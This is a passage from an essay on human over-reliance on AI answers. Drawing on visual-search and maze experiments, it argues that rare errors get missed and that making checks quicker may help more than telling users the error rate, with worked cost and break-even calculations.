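The last column shows that people missed fewer tools overall when tools were rarer. But when the share of pictures with tools fell tenfold, from 10% to 1%, the number missed fell only about fivefold. If people who check AI answers behave the same way, they will miss fewer errors when a system is more accurate, but the number they miss will fall proportionally less than the system's error rate.

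People may miss rare targets because, when they seldom find anything, they stop looking sooner and more readily decide that nothing is there. Another explanation is that some misses happen when people who are used to pressing "no" press it by mistake. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff reported in 2007 that people missed few rare targets if they could correct their last response. But Wolfe and colleagues later found that, with harder, luggage-like pictures, people missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

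Knowing the true error rate may not keep people checking carefully. People tend to miss targets that rarely appear in a visual search, and Johnny Lau and Liqiang Huang concluded in 2010 that this effect depends on how often people have recently found a target, not on how often they expect to find one. A user could therefore remember that 5% of an AI system's answers are wrong and still check less carefully after a run of correct ones.

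This research applies most directly to someone reading through a long AI summary or a page of code for mistakes. It applies less directly to looking up a single deadline, where the user only has to compare the AI's date with the one on the official page. But that user may stop looking things up altogether. If each check catches 80% of errors, a user will find an average of one error in every 25 checks when 5% of answers are wrong, and one in every 125 when 1% are. With $5,000 at stake, checking is well worthwhile at either rate, but after 124 checks that find nothing, it can easily seem pointless. LeClerc describes a similar pattern with weather warnings, finding that people judge a rare event less likely after repeatedly seeing it not happen than after only reading its probability.

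Airports deal with this by inserting images of fake weapons into the scans that screeners see. An employer could similarly plant errors in AI-written drafts and tell staff afterwards which ones they missed. The maker of a public chatbot could hardly do the same, because some users would act on the planted errors before learning they were false.

### Does making checks cheaper work better than informing people?

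The other way to get people to check more is to make checking easier. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, in which people over-relied on the AI less when its explanations were easier to check. Harder mazes took more effort to solve alone, so people used the AI's explanations more. They then accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's answer.

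Vasconcelos and colleagues also measured how much people value avoiding this effort by letting them choose between earning more money and having an easier task. People gave up some of the money to get the AI's help with harder mazes, or to get explanations that were easier to follow. The researchers conclude that over-reliance is "at least, in part, a strategic choice". If so, some of the people who never clicked on Theta's links had probably decided that checking a trivia answer wasn't worth a minute of their time, and telling them the error rate might not have changed their minds.

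Faster checks also change which questions an error rate is useful for. The table compares the five-minute search from earlier with checking against retrieved passages. In Irons and colleagues' study, people using those passages took 33 seconds and caught about 81% of errors.

| Loss from a wrong answer | Break-even error rate: five-minute search | Break-even error rate: 33 seconds with passages |
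|---|---|---|
| $5 | 42% | 4.5% |
| $50 | 4.2% | 0.5% |
| $5,000 | 0.04% | 0.005% |

Suppose a user thinks that 2% of answers are wrong and learns that the true rate is 5%. If checking an answer takes five minutes, they should start checking answers with $50 at stake. If it takes 33 seconds, they should already have been checking those, and should now start checking answers with $5 at stake. So knowing the error rate can still be useful when checks are quick, but people who don't know it lose less money from their mistakes.

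These studies' results give a rough idea of the possible gains, though none of them compared the two approaches directly. Suppose that 5 of 100 answers are wrong and that people check 30 of the 100 at random. If each check catches 80% of errors, they will catch 1.2 of the 5 on average. Telling them the error rate might raise that to about 1.5, if it worked as well as the successful experiments that Sheeran and colleagues reviewed. A button that got people to check half the answers, as Liao and Sundar's nearly did, would raise the average to 2. But if each check caught only one error in six, as clicking on Theta's links seems to have done, people would catch only 0.4 errors, fewer than without the button.
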